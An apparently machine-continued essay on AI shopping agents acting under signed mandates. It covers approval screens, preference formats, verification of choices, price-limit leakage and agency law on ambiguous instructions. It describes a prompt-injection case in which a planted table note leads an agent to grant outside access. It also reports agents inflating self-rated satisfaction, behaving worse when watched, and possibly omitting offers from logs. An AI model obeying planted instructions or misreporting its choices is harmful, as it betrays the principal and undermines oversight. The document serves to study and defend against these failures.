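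People can leave errors in an AI draft even after reading it aloud or editing it. In a newsroom case study, *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), an AI tool had introduced 11 of the 15 major errors that an editor found in video scripts. The presenters had read those lines aloud on camera. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) found that most people who edited AI descriptions of videos left in some of the subtle mistakes.

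Clinicians are an exception. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots rarely used AI-drafted replies to patients, and nearly always edited the ones they did use. They know the subject, answer for the reply, and could easily write it themselves. Someone approving product codes for a concert hall has a stake in the outcome, but doesn't know the subject and couldn't easily write the codes.

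### Writing first, and a second drafter

One remedy is for the principal to write down what they want before seeing a draft. The writers Röttger and colleagues studied had done this and still took the model's version, so it may not change what people approve. But it leaves an original to compare with the draft, which is more useful if the principal signs it. It also takes effort at a point when the principal may not know what is on sale, and most people could write little more than "close to the main stage".

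Another option is to have a different system draft or review the mandate. Comparing two drafts with a solver catches random mistakes better than it catches habits the systems share. In Röttger and colleagues' study, Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT all distorted opinions, and no two of them pushed significantly in opposite directions on any measure. A second model may therefore also count the floor as "near the stage". A reviewer that receives only the draft also lacks the detail about the wheelchair, but giving it the whole conversation exposes more private information.

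### Showing what the agent added

An approval screen could mark where each term came from:

```
Two tickets               from your instruction: "two tickets"
Up to $1000               from your instruction: "no more than $1000"
12 December               from the listing you had open
Floor, rows 1 to 60       agent's choice for "close to the main stage"
15 sellers                added by the agent
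Separate seats allowed    added by the agent
```

The agent would supply the quotations, and ordinary code could check that each one appears in the original and list any part of the instruction that no term refers to. The code couldn't judge whether 60 rows is a fair reading of "close", and it would miss the wheelchair unless the original included the earlier message. The marks may also be less useful when the instruction is short, because the agent then has to fill in most of the terms.

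Two papers support the general idea. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends separating what an agent may do from what the user asked for. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends that approval screens show what extra access a request would give and whether a less intrusive option exists. For the tickets, the screen could offer "box office only" beside the list of 15 sellers.

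There is better evidence for requiring people to give reasons for their choices. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave university students eight AI suggestions for improving a proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. Among the 129 students in the main comparison, those who only chose which suggestions to accept accepted 65% of the flawed ones. Those who also had to write a justification accepted 41%, and they accepted good suggestions about as often. Many of the justifications were superficial, and 41% is still high. An app could ask for a reason only where a term widens the agent's authority, such as the box about separate seats, because asking about every term would make delegating take longer than buying the tickets.

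### Fixing the purpose in advance

The person responsible for an agent can also set its limits before it starts work. *Permission isn't purpose* (Sinha and Zaharia, August 2026) describes this approach for Omnigent, open-source software from the data company Databricks. Omnigent checks every tool call against a declared intent and allows it, refuses it or asks a human.

Their example is an agent that checks the quality of a customer table and posts a summary to a dashboard. The agent can also give people access to tables, which it needs to do for other jobs. An attacker plants a note in the table asking the agent to give an outside "auditor" access. Without a declared intent, the agent grants the access and logs it as routine. With a declared intent, Omnigent lets the agent read the table, refuses the grant, and asks a human before the agent posts to the dashboard.

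For an agent that runs unattended, the owner writes the intent into its configuration, and the agent can't change it while running. The agent has no tool for removing or editing a policy, and a human must approve any new one. A new policy can't lift an old ban either, because a single refusal overrides any number of permissions. (In Mandato, permissions take precedence.)

Fixing the intent this early suits a company that runs the same check every night. Buying tickets for one concert has no design stage, so the provider could set only general rules, such as always asking before buying from a resale site. When a person sets the intent at the start of a session, Omnigent has the agent draft it from their description, which brings back the problem of an agent drafting its own mandate. Databricks demonstrated a single attack and reported no failure rates. Like Muruaga's system, Omnigent's check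 controls which actions run but not what passes through them.

### Reading doubts against the drafter

Under the contract law rule of *contra proferentem*, a court prefers the reading of an ambiguous term that goes against the party that wrote it, though many courts turn to the rule only after other methods have failed. Similarly, under EU consumer law, when the meaning of a term in a written contract is in doubt, the reading most favourable to the consumer prevails.

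Suppose the agent buys seats in row 58 and the principal complains to the agent's provider. The provider's software wrote "Floor, near the stage", so an arbitrator applying the rule would take the phrase to mean the front rows. This would give providers a reason to draft precisely, but it would also lead to longer screens and more questions. The rule wouldn't help with the ticked box, which is clear, or with the wheelchair, because the draft contains no term about access to interpret.

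The rule could also work against the principal. The agent acts on the principal's behalf, so in a dispute with the box office a court might treat the draft as the principal's own words. AP2's 2025 dispute guidance, which did not bind the payment networks, takes a somewhat similar approach. If an agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves the basket, the signed basket is the key evidence under the guidance. That is fair to a seller who saw only the signed order, but it leaves the principal to recover any loss from the provider that drafted the order.

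## Recording preferences and trade-offs

A $1000 cap on the concert tickets gives an agent no reason to spend less. An agent that always spent $999 would comply, and so would one that chose at random among the seats within the cap. The cap only separates acceptable purchases from unacceptable ones. None of AP2's constraint types ranks the acceptable purchases, as a preference would.

Researchers who test negotiating agents have to supply both a limit and a way to score the deals within it. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of price negotiation, the buyer's agent has a limit it must never exceed. The agent's score is the limit minus the price it agrees to pay, or zero if there is no deal. A deal one dollar under the limit is therefore allowed but scores almost nothing.

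### Three offers under $1000

Suppose the agent finds three pairs of tickets for the right night, alike in everything but price and row:

| Offer | Price | Row |
|---|---|---|
| A | $990 | 4 |
| B | $700 | 9 |
| C | $720 | 12 |

All three pass the cap. C costs more than B and is farther from the stage, so nobody who wants cheap, close seats would choose it. Whether A or B is better depends on how much the principal would pay to sit five rows closer. A simple formula makes this explicit:

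```
value = 1000 - price - w × row
```

Here w is what the principal would pay to move the pair one row forward. A is worth 10 − 4w and B is worth 300 − 9w, so A is worth more only if 5w is more than 290, that is, if w is more than $58.

| Offer | Value if w = $20 | Value if w = $70 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −70 | −270 |
| B | 120 | −330 |
| C | 40 | −560 |

The 1000 in the formula is the spending cap, not what the concert is worth to the principal, so the agent can use the formula to rank the offers but not to decide whether to buy at all. The negative numbers therefore don't mean that the principal would rather stay at home.

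### Ways to write a preference down

Ranked goals are the easiest to state. If the principal ranks closeness above price, the agent buys A, and if price comes first, it buys B. The weakness is that the lower goal matters only in a tie. If a pair in row 5 cost $400, an agent that ranked closeness first would still buy A, paying $590 more to move up one row.

The principal could instead set targets with tolerances, such as within two rows of row 8 and within $100 of $750. Only B fits. This requires two numbers for each attribute, and the principal has to know roughly what good seats cost. Read literally, the price target would also rule out a bargain at $500, so its tolerance should only limit how far the price can go above the target. The principal also has to decide what the agent should do if nothing fits.

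With weights like the w in the formula, an app can compare any two offers, but few people could say what a row is worth to them. The app could ask an easier question, such as whether they would rather have A or B. If they choose B, w is at most $58, which is enough to choose among these three offers. The formula also assumes that every row is worth the same, though moving from row 10 to row 5 may matter much more than moving from row 40 to row 35.

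People often state preferences without numbers. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) describes a way to record them as a conditional preference network. For each attribute, the person identifies which other attributes affect their choice, then ranks the options for each combination of those attributes' values, assuming everything else is equal. In the paper's example, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, white wine with the fish and red wine with the vegetables. Software can then work out that fish soup with white wine is the best combination and vegetable soup with white wine the worst. Similarly, a concertgoer might prefer the floor if it has seats and a side block if the floor is standing only.

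"Close to the main stage" is probably a preference of this kind. It means closer seats are better if other things are equal, not that they are better at any price. If it is recorded this way, together with a preference for lower prices, B ranks above C, but A and B are not ranked against each other. Boutilier and colleagues accept this limit because they designed their statements to leave trade-offs open. Comparing two options in a large network can also take a lot of computation, although tickets have few attributes.

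PDDL3, a language for software that plans sequences of actions, puts a price on each broken preference. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, distinguish strong goals, which every valid plan must achieve, from preferences, which a plan may violate at a cost set by the user. For the tickets, this might look like the following (the names are invented and the layout is simplified):

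```
(:goal (and (have-two-tickets)
            (preference front (<= (row) 5))
            (preference near  (<= (row) 10))))
(:metric minimize
   (+ (price)
      (* 200 (is-violated front))
      (* 150 (is-violated near))))
```

A costs $990 and breaks neither preference. B misses the front rows, for a total of $900 including the penalty, and C breaks both preferences, for a total of $1070. The agent buys B, but it would buy A if the penalty for missing the front rows were more than $290. The original version of PDDL3 doesn't measure how badly a plan misses a preference, so row 6 and row 9 count equally as missing the front rows. The principal therefore has to choose the cutoffs as well as the penalties.

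Priced preferences don't need special planning software. *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner, 2014) replaces each preference with a compulsory final step, which is free if the plan satisfied the preference and otherwise costs whatever the preference was worth. The best plan is then the one with the lowest total cost. In a comparison with specialized planners working on the original versions, a standard planner using this method produced the best plan in nearly nine out of ten of the 110 test problems. The method would also suit a record of delegated intent, because the plan for buying B would contain an explicit step for giving up the front rows, priced at $200.

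| Form | What the person has to supply | Result for the three offers |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked goals | An order of importance | A if closeness comes first, B if price does |
| Targets | A target and a tolerance for each attribute | B, with the numbers above |
| Weights | What each row is worth | A above $58 a row, B below it |
| Conditional preferences | An order for each attribute in each case | Rules out C, leaves A and B open |
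| PDDL3 | Cutoffs, and a penalty for missing each one | B, or A if missing the front costs over $290 |

None of these can record a preference the principal doesn't have yet. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of shopping agents, includes preferences for unusual product options that a shopper is unlikely to think of unprompted. Someone who learns that row 9 has extra legroom may start to care about legroom, even though they didn't mention it when they signed.

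### Checking the choice afterward

A verifier with a list of the offers the agent saw can check whether the agent bought a dominated one, meaning that another offer was at least as good on every recorded attribute and better on at least one. For example, B dominates C. The check doesn't require w, so every verifier that knows lower prices and lower rows are better will get the same answer. A mandate could ban dominated purchases as a hard constraint.

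The mandate would have to set the list of attributes in advance. Otherwise the agent's provider could defend buying C by pointing out that its seats are on the aisle. A long list causes a similar problem, because almost any purchase will be the best on at least one of ten attributes.

If the record includes a weight, the verifier can also calculate how far the purchase fell short of the best offer. With w at $20, an agent that bought C got a value of $40 when it could have had $120, a shortfall of $80. The mandate could allow a shortfall of up to $50, and a rough estimate of w would then be good enough. At $50 a row B is better than A by $40, and at $65 a row A is better by $35, so buying either A or B would be within the allowance.

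*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) measures agents in nearly this way. Its bargaining tests score both the best offer that either agent proposed and the deal the two agents reached, with 1 meaning an even split of the gains. When two copies of Grok 4.7 knew each other's limits and could exchange six messages, the best offers averaged 0.97 and the final deals 0.17. The agents always reached a deal, so the rate of agreement alone would not have shown this gap.

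The seller usually can't run either check, because it sees only its own offers. The principal's provider or someone reviewing the purchase later would have to run them, and both would depend on the agent keeping an honest log. If the agent left B out of the log, C would look like the best choice for a principal with w at $20.

The agent therefore shouldn't write the log itself. A proxy like Mandato's, which sits between an agent and its tools, could save each seller's response as it arrives. Some responses already contain most of the needed information. ArthurChiao's *An Illustrated Guide to AP2* (2025) reproduces the messages from a demonstration in which a user wants an espresso maker and the seller's software returns three offers, at $89.99, $249.00 and $599.99. Each offer has a refund period and an expiry time half an hour later. The expiry time matters because an offer that expired before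 the agent chose shouldn't count against the agent. The seller's signature field is empty in this demonstration, so the messages alone wouldn't prove that the seller made these offers.

Signatures would prevent the agent from inventing or altering offers, but not from leaving them out. Even a complete log shows only what the agent found, and an agent that searched one site may have missed a better pair on another. A best-execution review can compare a trade with public records of share prices, but ticket prices have no such record.

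### How agents handle stated preferences

Agents in one experiment treated a stated preference much like the top item in a ranking. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between pairs of products on a simulated shopping site, in more than 80,000 trials. When no preference was stated, 13 of the models were 15 to 34 percentage points more likely to choose the cheaper product, compared with 9.4 points for 30 people making the same choices.

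Six of the models also received a short description of the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget." The agents then largely ignored every attribute except the one in the description. In a separate test, small differences in price or rating were enough to sway the agents, and larger ones had little additional effect. If such an agent were told that the principal wants to be close to the stage, it would probably buy A whether the five rows cost $29 more or $290 more. These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may weigh attributes more finely.

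Completing a task is weak evidence that an agent chose well. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), agents played customers using Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. They completed their tasks but chose different products from the human participants. The agents still rated their own satisfaction at 3.97 out of 5 on average, so an agent's report that it met the person's wishes is also weak evidence that it did.

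People may not notice when their agent gets them a poor result. For *Project Deal*, Anthropic had its Claude model interview employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices and how they wanted to negotiate. Each employee then got an agent that traded for them on Slack. Anthropic ran four versions of the market. Two used only its Opus model, and two used a mix of Opus and the weaker Haiku. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* reports that the company assigned the models at random in the mixed versions.

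According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, 69 employees took part in the marketplace experiment, and their agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. On average, Opus agents sold items for $2.68 more and bought them for $2.45 less than agents using a weaker model. These differences are large relative to the average deal of about $22, but participants didn't clearly notice when a weaker model represented them. A log of the offers would have given them something to compare.

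People may also turn down offers that score well. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) had 243 people play trading games with an AI that advised them, coached them or traded for them. Participants preferred the adviser, but groups earned the most when the AI traded for them, partly because people changed or ignored its suggestions in the other versions. The researchers attribute this to cautious social norms. Gains were the only objective in the game, but a principal who rejects the agent's choice of tickets might have a preference that nobody recorded.

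A score based only on price also misses how the agent got that price. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a simulated user's presence led a negotiating agent to get better results for that user, but also made misaligned behavior more common. This held for all three models that played the user.

### What a price limit tells the seller

A buyer's agent needs to know the buyer's price limit so that it can tell when to walk away, but a seller who learns the limit knows how much to charge. People selling through an agent have the same problem. In one test from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), the owner of a used car asks for $15,000, would accept as little as $12,000, and tells the agent not to reveal that there is a minimum. The buyer opens by asking for the lowest price the seller would take.

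Bargaining tests by Erdogan and colleagues show how much revealing both sides' price limits can change a deal. A buyer agent and a seller agent negotiated over one item, exchanging only an offer and a reply. When two copies of GPT-5.1 were told only that a profitable deal was possible, a seller that made the offer kept 68.8% of the gains on average. When each was also told the other's limit, that share rose to 97.3%. If the buyer made the offer, the seller's share fell from 27.4% to 0.4%. Online shops usually resemble the case where the seller makes the offer, because the shop names a price and the customer accepts it or leaves.

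In these tests, each agent knew the other's limit, whereas a leaked mandate would reveal only the buyer's. In other tests, only one agent knew the other's limit, and that agent could still do worse than its uninformed opponent if it moved second. Longer conversations reduced GPT-5.1's advantage from going first. With six messages and both limits known, the seller kept 74.5% of the gains when it went first and 32.6% when it went second.

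Offers can also reveal a limit. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trains seller agents to deal with several buyers. Every buyer opens at 25 to 30% of the list price regardless of its budget, so that the sellers can't tell from first offers which buyers have the most money.

A box office with fixed prices can't charge the principal more for row 9, but if it knew about the $1000 limit, it could show the agent only the $990 pair. A seller that sets prices individually would learn even more from a recorded weight. Suppose the row 4 pair normally cost $800, and the seller knew that the principal valued each row closer to the stage at $50. It could raise the price to almost $950 before the $700 pair in row 9 became the better buy.

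The early AP2 sample code avoided this problem by keeping price guidance out of the intent mandate, so the seller in the espresso demonstration made its three offers without knowing what the user could afford.

Version 0.2 instead puts the limit in the payment mandate. AP2 shares that mandate with the credential provider (the firm that supplies the card or other payment method), the payment network and the seller's payment processor, but not with the seller.

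The separation isn't complete, because AP2 lets one company fill several roles. A seller that processes its own payments, or provides the payment method, would see the limit. In AP2's example of a purchase made while the principal is away, the token containing the payment mandates passes through the seller on its way to the processor, and the seller can read the limit if the token isn't encrypted. By then the seller has already signed an order at a fixed price, so knowing the limit would mainly help it with the next sale.

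Hiding everything also has a drawback, since a seller that knows nothing about the principal's wishes can't suggest suitable seats. Erdogan and colleagues also had agents trade several kinds of goods, telling them either how the other side ranked the goods or exactly how much the other side valued each one. GPT-6 Sol achieved 97.7% of the possible gains with rankings and 90.8% with exact values, while Claude Sonnet 5 achieved 72.1% with rankings and 85.6% with exact values. With ten kinds of goods, exact values helped nine of the ten models.

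For two tickets, a sensible compromise would be to tell the seller that closer seats are better but keep the value of each row private. The mandate could include a hash of that value combined with a long random string, which would fix the value at signing without revealing it. The principal's provider would keep the value and the string in case of a dispute.

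## How courts and dispute bodies read an agent's instructions

A signed instruction settles which words the principal approved. If the principal later objects to a purchase, a court, a bank's dispute team or an arbitrator still has to decide what those words allowed. Courts have done this for human agents for well over a century, using different standards for different kinds of instruction.

### Four standards, two purchases

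Suppose the principal signed the plain sentence about the tickets, and the agent bought either the $980 pair at the back of the hall or a $1010 pair in the front row.

Under a literal standard, the adjudicator compares the purchase only with the words of the instruction. The front-row pair fails because $1010 is more than $1000, and the back pair fails because the last row is not close to the stage. But the back pair passes if the record contains only an event, a quantity and a price.

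The adjudicator could instead try to establish what the principal privately meant. Two people might sign the same sentence when one would gladly pay another $10 and the other has exactly $1000 in the bank. By this standard, only the first has authorised the front-row pair. But neither the agent nor the seller could have known which person they were dealing with, and a principal who regrets a purchase can easily misremember what they meant.

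US agency law mostly uses a third approach. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises that law in its Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. Under section 2.02 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2024), the principal's meaning of a word governs if the agent knows it. Otherwise, the agent must read the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context, anything it has notice of, and its duty of loyalty to the principal.

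Under this standard, the back pair is clearly unauthorised. The front-row pair probably is too, because "no more than" leaves little to interpret. It might be authorised if the principal had accepted $1015 tickets last month under the same instruction without complaint, since the agent would have some reason to think the limit was approximate. Fees give the agent a weaker argument. If the seats cost $960 and booking fees added $50, the agent could claim that the limit covered only the seats, but "spend" suggests the whole bill.

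An adjudicator might also judge the purchase by the purpose of the task. The principal wanted a good view of a concert, which the front row provides for 1% over budget and the back row doesn't provide at all. Section 2.02 gives purpose a limited role by letting an agent do whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. In the casebook's example, someone hired to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's account but not a gaming system. Buying gasoline fills a gap in the driver's instructions, whereas paying $1010 for a ticket would contradict the concertgoer's.

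| Standard | $980 pair at the back | $1010 pair in the front row |
|---|---|---|
| Literal wording | Unauthorised, unless the record has no term about seats | Unauthorised |
| Private meaning | Unauthorised | Depends on whether this principal would have paid $10 more |
| Reasonable agent | Unauthorised | Unauthorised, unless past dealings suggest some leeway |
| Purpose | Unauthorised | Probably authorised |

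If the signed sentence survives, all four standards give the same answer for the back pair, so keeping the sentence matters more there than choosing the standard.

### Ambiguous orders

The leading English case on ambiguous orders is *Ireland v Livingston*, which the House of Lords decided in 1872. An English merchant wrote to agents in Mauritius for 500 tons of sugar, adding that 50 tons more or less didn't matter if it helped them find a suitable ship. The agents could get only about 400 tons, which they bought and shipped. The merchant refused the cargo because he had wanted at least 450 tons in one ship. The agents had read the letter as an order they could fill in parts. The lower courts disagreed, and the Lords found for the agents. If an order can be read in two ways and the agent honestly acts on one of them, the principal can't reject the result because they meant the other, since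 they could have written more clearly.

The rule protects an agent that buys row 12 in a large arena for someone who asked for "close" seats but privately meant the first five rows. It doesn't protect an agent that buys the last row, because "close" can't mean that.

It also matters who wrote the ambiguous words. In *Kinnear v. Powell*, an 1893 New York case in which a principal claimed damages over freight rates, the court observed that the defendants would not have been liable if the disputed phrase had come from the principal's own letters of instruction. When an agent drafts the mandate and the principal merely approves it, a vague phrase may be the agent's own, which makes the argument for excusing the agent much weaker. Some courts read a contract against its drafter for the same reason.

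A court in Colombo went further than the Lords had. In 1916 Weiss, a London merchant, cabled his representative Bonas: "Oil holidays. You cable Alim renew." Weiss wanted a seller, Alim, to renew an expired offer of coconut oil so that Weiss could look for a buyer. Bonas thought he was being told to accept the offer if Alim renewed it, and bought 150 tons. Weiss refused to confirm the purchase. In *Majeed v. Weiss et al*, a 1921 judgment reproduced in the LawNet database, the Chief Justice accepted that the cable, read strictly, contained no direction to buy. But he reasoned that cables are short and leave the reader to fill in gaps, and that Bonas had read this one reasonably. He held Weiss to the contract and described this as a step beyond the earlier cases.

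A short instruction to an AI agent also leaves a lot unstated, so the Colombo reasoning would favour agents that fill gaps. It should be applied carefully, because it could turn "Let me know when the tickets go on sale" into permission to buy them.

### When the agent should have asked

Bonas didn't understand the cable, so he forwarded it to Alim and asked what it meant, even though Alim was selling the oil. The court didn't fault him for this, but a later English court might have.

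*European Asian Bank AG v Punjab and Sind Bank (No 2)* (1983) arose from a sale of cloves from Singapore to India. The buyers' bank had issued a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents specified documents. Another bank paid the seller early and claimed the money back from the issuing bank, which refused and alleged fraud. The banks also disputed whether the credit's unclear terms allowed the second bank to do this.

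Lord Justice Robert Goff said that someone may rely on their own reading of an unclear instruction only if they acted reasonably in all the circumstances. When the ambiguity is obvious on the face of the document, it may be right to ask the principal first if time permits, especially given modern communications. The remarks about asking didn't decide the case, because the second bank won on the ground that the issuing bank had told it that it could act under the credit and would be paid. They are still a sensible limit on *Ireland v Livingston*.

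In 1983 modern communications meant the telephone and telex. An agent on the principal's phone can ask a question in seconds, which makes a guess harder to excuse. "If time permits" still matters when a concert sells out within minutes. But the ambiguity in "close to the main stage" is obvious as soon as the principal types it, perhaps a week before the sale, and a careful agent would ask then which blocks count as close.

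Lack of time can excuse an agent's guess about an unclear instruction, but it doesn't excuse breaking a clear price limit. The agent could ask the principal to raise the limit for the $1010 pair, but if the principal doesn't answer in time, the agent has to let the seats go.

Banks have a narrower duty to ask. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court rejected a general duty on banks to question a customer's own clear payment instruction. Fountain Court's *Tacking fraud a duty of inquiry or a duty if on inquiry* (2026) explains that when an agent gives the instruction, the bank must make inquiries if it has reasonable grounds to believe the agent is trying to defraud the customer. A single $1010 payment to a box office wouldn't give a bank such grounds. Forty payments to an unknown resale site overnight might, but the case law concerns dishonest people, and an AI agent misled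 by a malicious web page isn't dishonest in that sense.

### Documents that courts read strictly

Courts give less latitude when a third party relies on a formal document. English courts read a power of attorney, a document that authorises someone to act for another, as granting only the powers it states and those necessary to carry them out. In *Jacobs v Morris* (1902), an Australian merchant had given his London agent a power of attorney to buy goods and sign bills of exchange in connection with the business. The agent used it to borrow £4,000. The Court of Appeal held that the power didn't cover borrowing, and the lenders, who hadn't read the document, couldn't recover the money from the merchant.

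Courts read letters of credit even more strictly. In *Swotbooks.com Ltd v Royal Bank of Scotland Plc* (2011), an online bookseller's bank had promised to pay a German wholesaler if it presented documents including an invoice and a transport document. The wholesaler presented a letter from the courier DHL confirming 10,641 packages, with a list of consignments that the wholesaler had supplied. The bank paid £231,021.49. Both sides agreed that the wholesaler had supplied thousands of books and that the bookseller owed it at least that much. The High Court still held that the DHL letter didn't comply with the credit, because DHL hadn't issued the letter when it received the goods and the letter gave no dates or destinations.

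The judge quoted Viscount Sumner's 1926 explanation that a bank should not decide "what will do well enough". A bank is safe if it follows its instructions exactly, but it departs from them at its own risk. This rule suits a bank that handles thousands of documents and knows little about the trade behind them.

A seller or payment firm checking a mandate in code is in much the same position as the bank in *Swotbooks*, which was not supposed to look beyond the documents. On the strict standard, the $1010 pair fails, and the back pair passes if the mandate has no seating term. Literal reading is therefore a reasonable rule for verifiers but a poor test of whether the agent did its job, because the agent also had the conversation to go by.

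### What the seller was entitled to believe

Agency law already separates these two relationships. Under section 2.01 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, when it acts, that the principal wants the action. Apparent authority depends instead on what the third party reasonably believes, and that belief must be traceable to something the principal said or did (Open Casebook, *Apparent Authority*, 2025). A principal can therefore owe a seller for a purchase that the agent had no actual authority to make.

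The Colombo court also found against Weiss on this ground. He had described Bonas as "our representative" and "our Madras house", had let him use the firm's name on his notepaper, and had sent him to Colombo to deal with problems. The court concluded that a reasonable businessman in Alim's position would have accepted that Bonas was acting with authority.

When an AI agent makes a purchase, the mandate is the principal's clearest statement to the seller. A seller that receives a valid mandate for two tickets, with no seating term, can reasonably believe that the principal authorised two seats at the back. It can't easily claim to believe the principal authorised a purchase that breaks a limit it was shown.

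Principals can also lose their objection by what they do afterward. Weiss took delivery of 48 tons of the oil in London and accounted for it at the contract price, so the court held that he had ratified the contract in any case. Someone who complains about the back seats and then goes to the concert may likewise lose their objection against the box office, though they might still have a claim against the agent's provider.

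### When the agent is a model

The *Restatement* treats a computer program as its user's tool, not as a legal agent. A court or dispute body can still use section 2.02 to judge how well the program read its instructions, but the test was designed for human beliefs and may not work on a model.

The argument for applying the test to AI agents is that most of it is objective. An adjudicator can ask how a reasonable person with the same information would have read "close to the main stage" without deciding whether the model believed anything. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that the law should apply objective standards to AI because it lacks intentions, and that people shouldn't owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human agent with an AI one. The evidence may also be better than for a human agent. If the provider kept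 the conversation, an adjudicator can check whether the principal mentioned a friend's wheelchair, whereas a human agent might honestly have forgotten.

However, parts of the doctrine do depend on the agent's state of mind. *Ireland v Livingston* protects an agent that acted honestly. In a case about an ambiguous telegram containing the words "plug for us", a North Carolina court applied a version of the rule that protects an agent who "in fact is misled" (case.law reproduces the opinion). A model's written explanation of its choice is weak evidence that it was misled, because the explanation may not describe what caused the choice.

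An agent's actual belief can also narrow its authority. In one of the *Restatement*'s illustrations, a photographer lets her business manager endorse and deposit checks, and the manager understands that this is all he may do. A legend on the back of one check states that endorsement releases all claims against the payer. The manager has no authority to release claims. An AI shopping agent faces a similar problem whenever a checkout page requires it to accept terms, but it may have no belief about the limits of its role to examine.

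Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds agency law useful for identifying the problems but doubts that its usual remedies will be enough. He argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement work less well on systems that make hard-to-interpret decisions at great speed and scale.

The case for excusing honest mistakes is weaker at scale. When a human agent misreads one unclear letter, the rule in *Ireland v Livingston* puts the loss on the person who wrote it. If a model treats the whole floor as "close to the stage" for 10,000 customers, its provider has had the chance to notice and correct the error. Excusing each purchase as a fair reading of an unclear sentence would give the provider little reason to do so, especially if it earned commission on the tickets.

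The objective half of section 2.02 therefore applies better to AI agents than the half about belief does. An adjudicator could ask whether a competent human agent with the same messages would have read the instruction that way or asked for clarification. It is harder to decide what counts as notice when the model's input no longer included the earlier messages. If the provider's software discarded the message about the wheelchair, it seems fairer to treat the provider as having notice, because the principal did tell the agent and had no control over what the software kept.

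### Who bears the loss

Deciding that an agent exceeded its authority doesn't settle who pays. For debit cards and bank transfers in the US, Regulation E is the main rule limiting consumers' liability for unauthorised electronic transfers. It doesn't count a transfer as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the means of access, such as a card or a code. According to the official commentary, a consumer who lets someone make transfers is fully liable when that person exceeds the authority given, until the consumer notifies the bank that the person is no longer authorised. Goodwin reads this as covering AI agents given payment credentials. On that reading, the principal would be liable to the bank for the $1010 purchase even if it exceeded the agent's authority under every standard of interpretation.

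Regulation Z caps a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. Use is unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Agency law determines whether the user had authority, and it often helps the cardholder less than the $50 cap suggests.

In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), an Alabama cardholder lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The cardholder had also written to American Express asking it not to let the account go over $1,000. The associate charged about $5,300. The court held that the cardholder owed the money because he had voluntarily let the associate use the card, so the charges were not unauthorised. A limit set in a letter evidently gives little protection if nobody enforces it. A signed limit that the payment firm must check before paying gives the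 principal a better argument, because the firm can hardly claim it believed a $1,010 payment was within a $1,000 limit.

The back pair causes a different problem because the seller delivered the seats it described. The principal therefore has no obvious ground for a card dispute over faulty or missing goods. The complaint is about the agent's choice, and the agent's provider may have no role in the card network's dispute process.

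The published rules for agent purchases leave much of this open. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, helps sellers recognise approved agents, which is separate from interpreting those agents' instructions. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent and version 0.2 of AP2 both leave disputes out of scope, although AP2 specifies how to check the evidence.

### What evidence survives

Under AP2, the seller must return a checkout receipt when it accepts or rejects a purchase, and the payment processor must return a signed payment receipt. In a dispute, whoever examines the file must:

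1. Check the closed checkout mandate again under the seller's rules, including any limits the principal signed.
2. Recompute the hash of the seller's signed order and compare it with the one in the mandate.
3. Confirm that the checkout receipt refers to the hash of that mandate.
4. Check the payment mandate against the same order, and the payment receipt against the payment mandate.

If every step succeeds, AP2 treats the two mandates as evidence of what the user and each party saw. For the $1010 pair, the file should contain a payment receipt that records an error. If the payment went through, the file would show a signed limit of 100000 cents and a payment of 101000 cents, so the payment firms could not blame the principal's wording.

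Every step may succeed for the back pair, because the file may contain nothing about the stage. AP2 makes it easy for the seller to show that it did nothing wrong, but the principal needs the original instruction, which has to come from somewhere else.

AP2 also divides the evidence among several parties. The credential provider, the network and the payment processor may hold the payment evidence, but only the shopping agent and the seller may hold the checkout evidence, which includes the order. A bank deciding the principal's complaint would therefore have to get the order from one of the two parties with the most to lose. They couldn't alter it without breaking a hash, but they could fail to produce it. AP2's documentation suggests an automated way for others to request the checkout mandate, using an identifier in the payment mandate, but leaves both that method and the retention period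 for records to be settled later.

### Where to take the complaint

Even with good evidence, a principal or anyone else harmed by an agent's action needs to know where to send it. *Contestability Bindings for Authorized Agent Actions* (Pinto, 2026) proposes putting this information into the authorisation before the agent acts. It is an individual Internet-Draft from August 2026 with no official standing.

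In Pinto's example, a platform authorises an agent to suspend Alice's account. The authorisation is signed and the agent's receipt is valid, but Alice wasn't a party to either and can't tell from them where to object, how long she has, or whether the platform changed the procedure after suspending her.

Under the proposal, the authorisation contains the hash of a signed object that names the forum, the address for complaints, the rules on who may file, the procedure and the deadline. Changing any of these later would change the hash. In the sample object, Alice has 30 days, counted from authenticated evidence that the notice reached her. The platform's timestamp can't start that period. If the action disables an account, there must be at least one way to get this information without logging in to that account.

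The forum can sign each authorisation, or publish a signed statement accepting a whole class of them so that nobody has to contact it before every purchase. Software checking the object reports whether the issuer alone, several parties together or a trusted outsider chose the forum. It never reports that a forum is independent, because signatures can't show that. Pinto also leaves others to decide who has the right to complain, what remedy they should get and whether any of this is legally enforceable.

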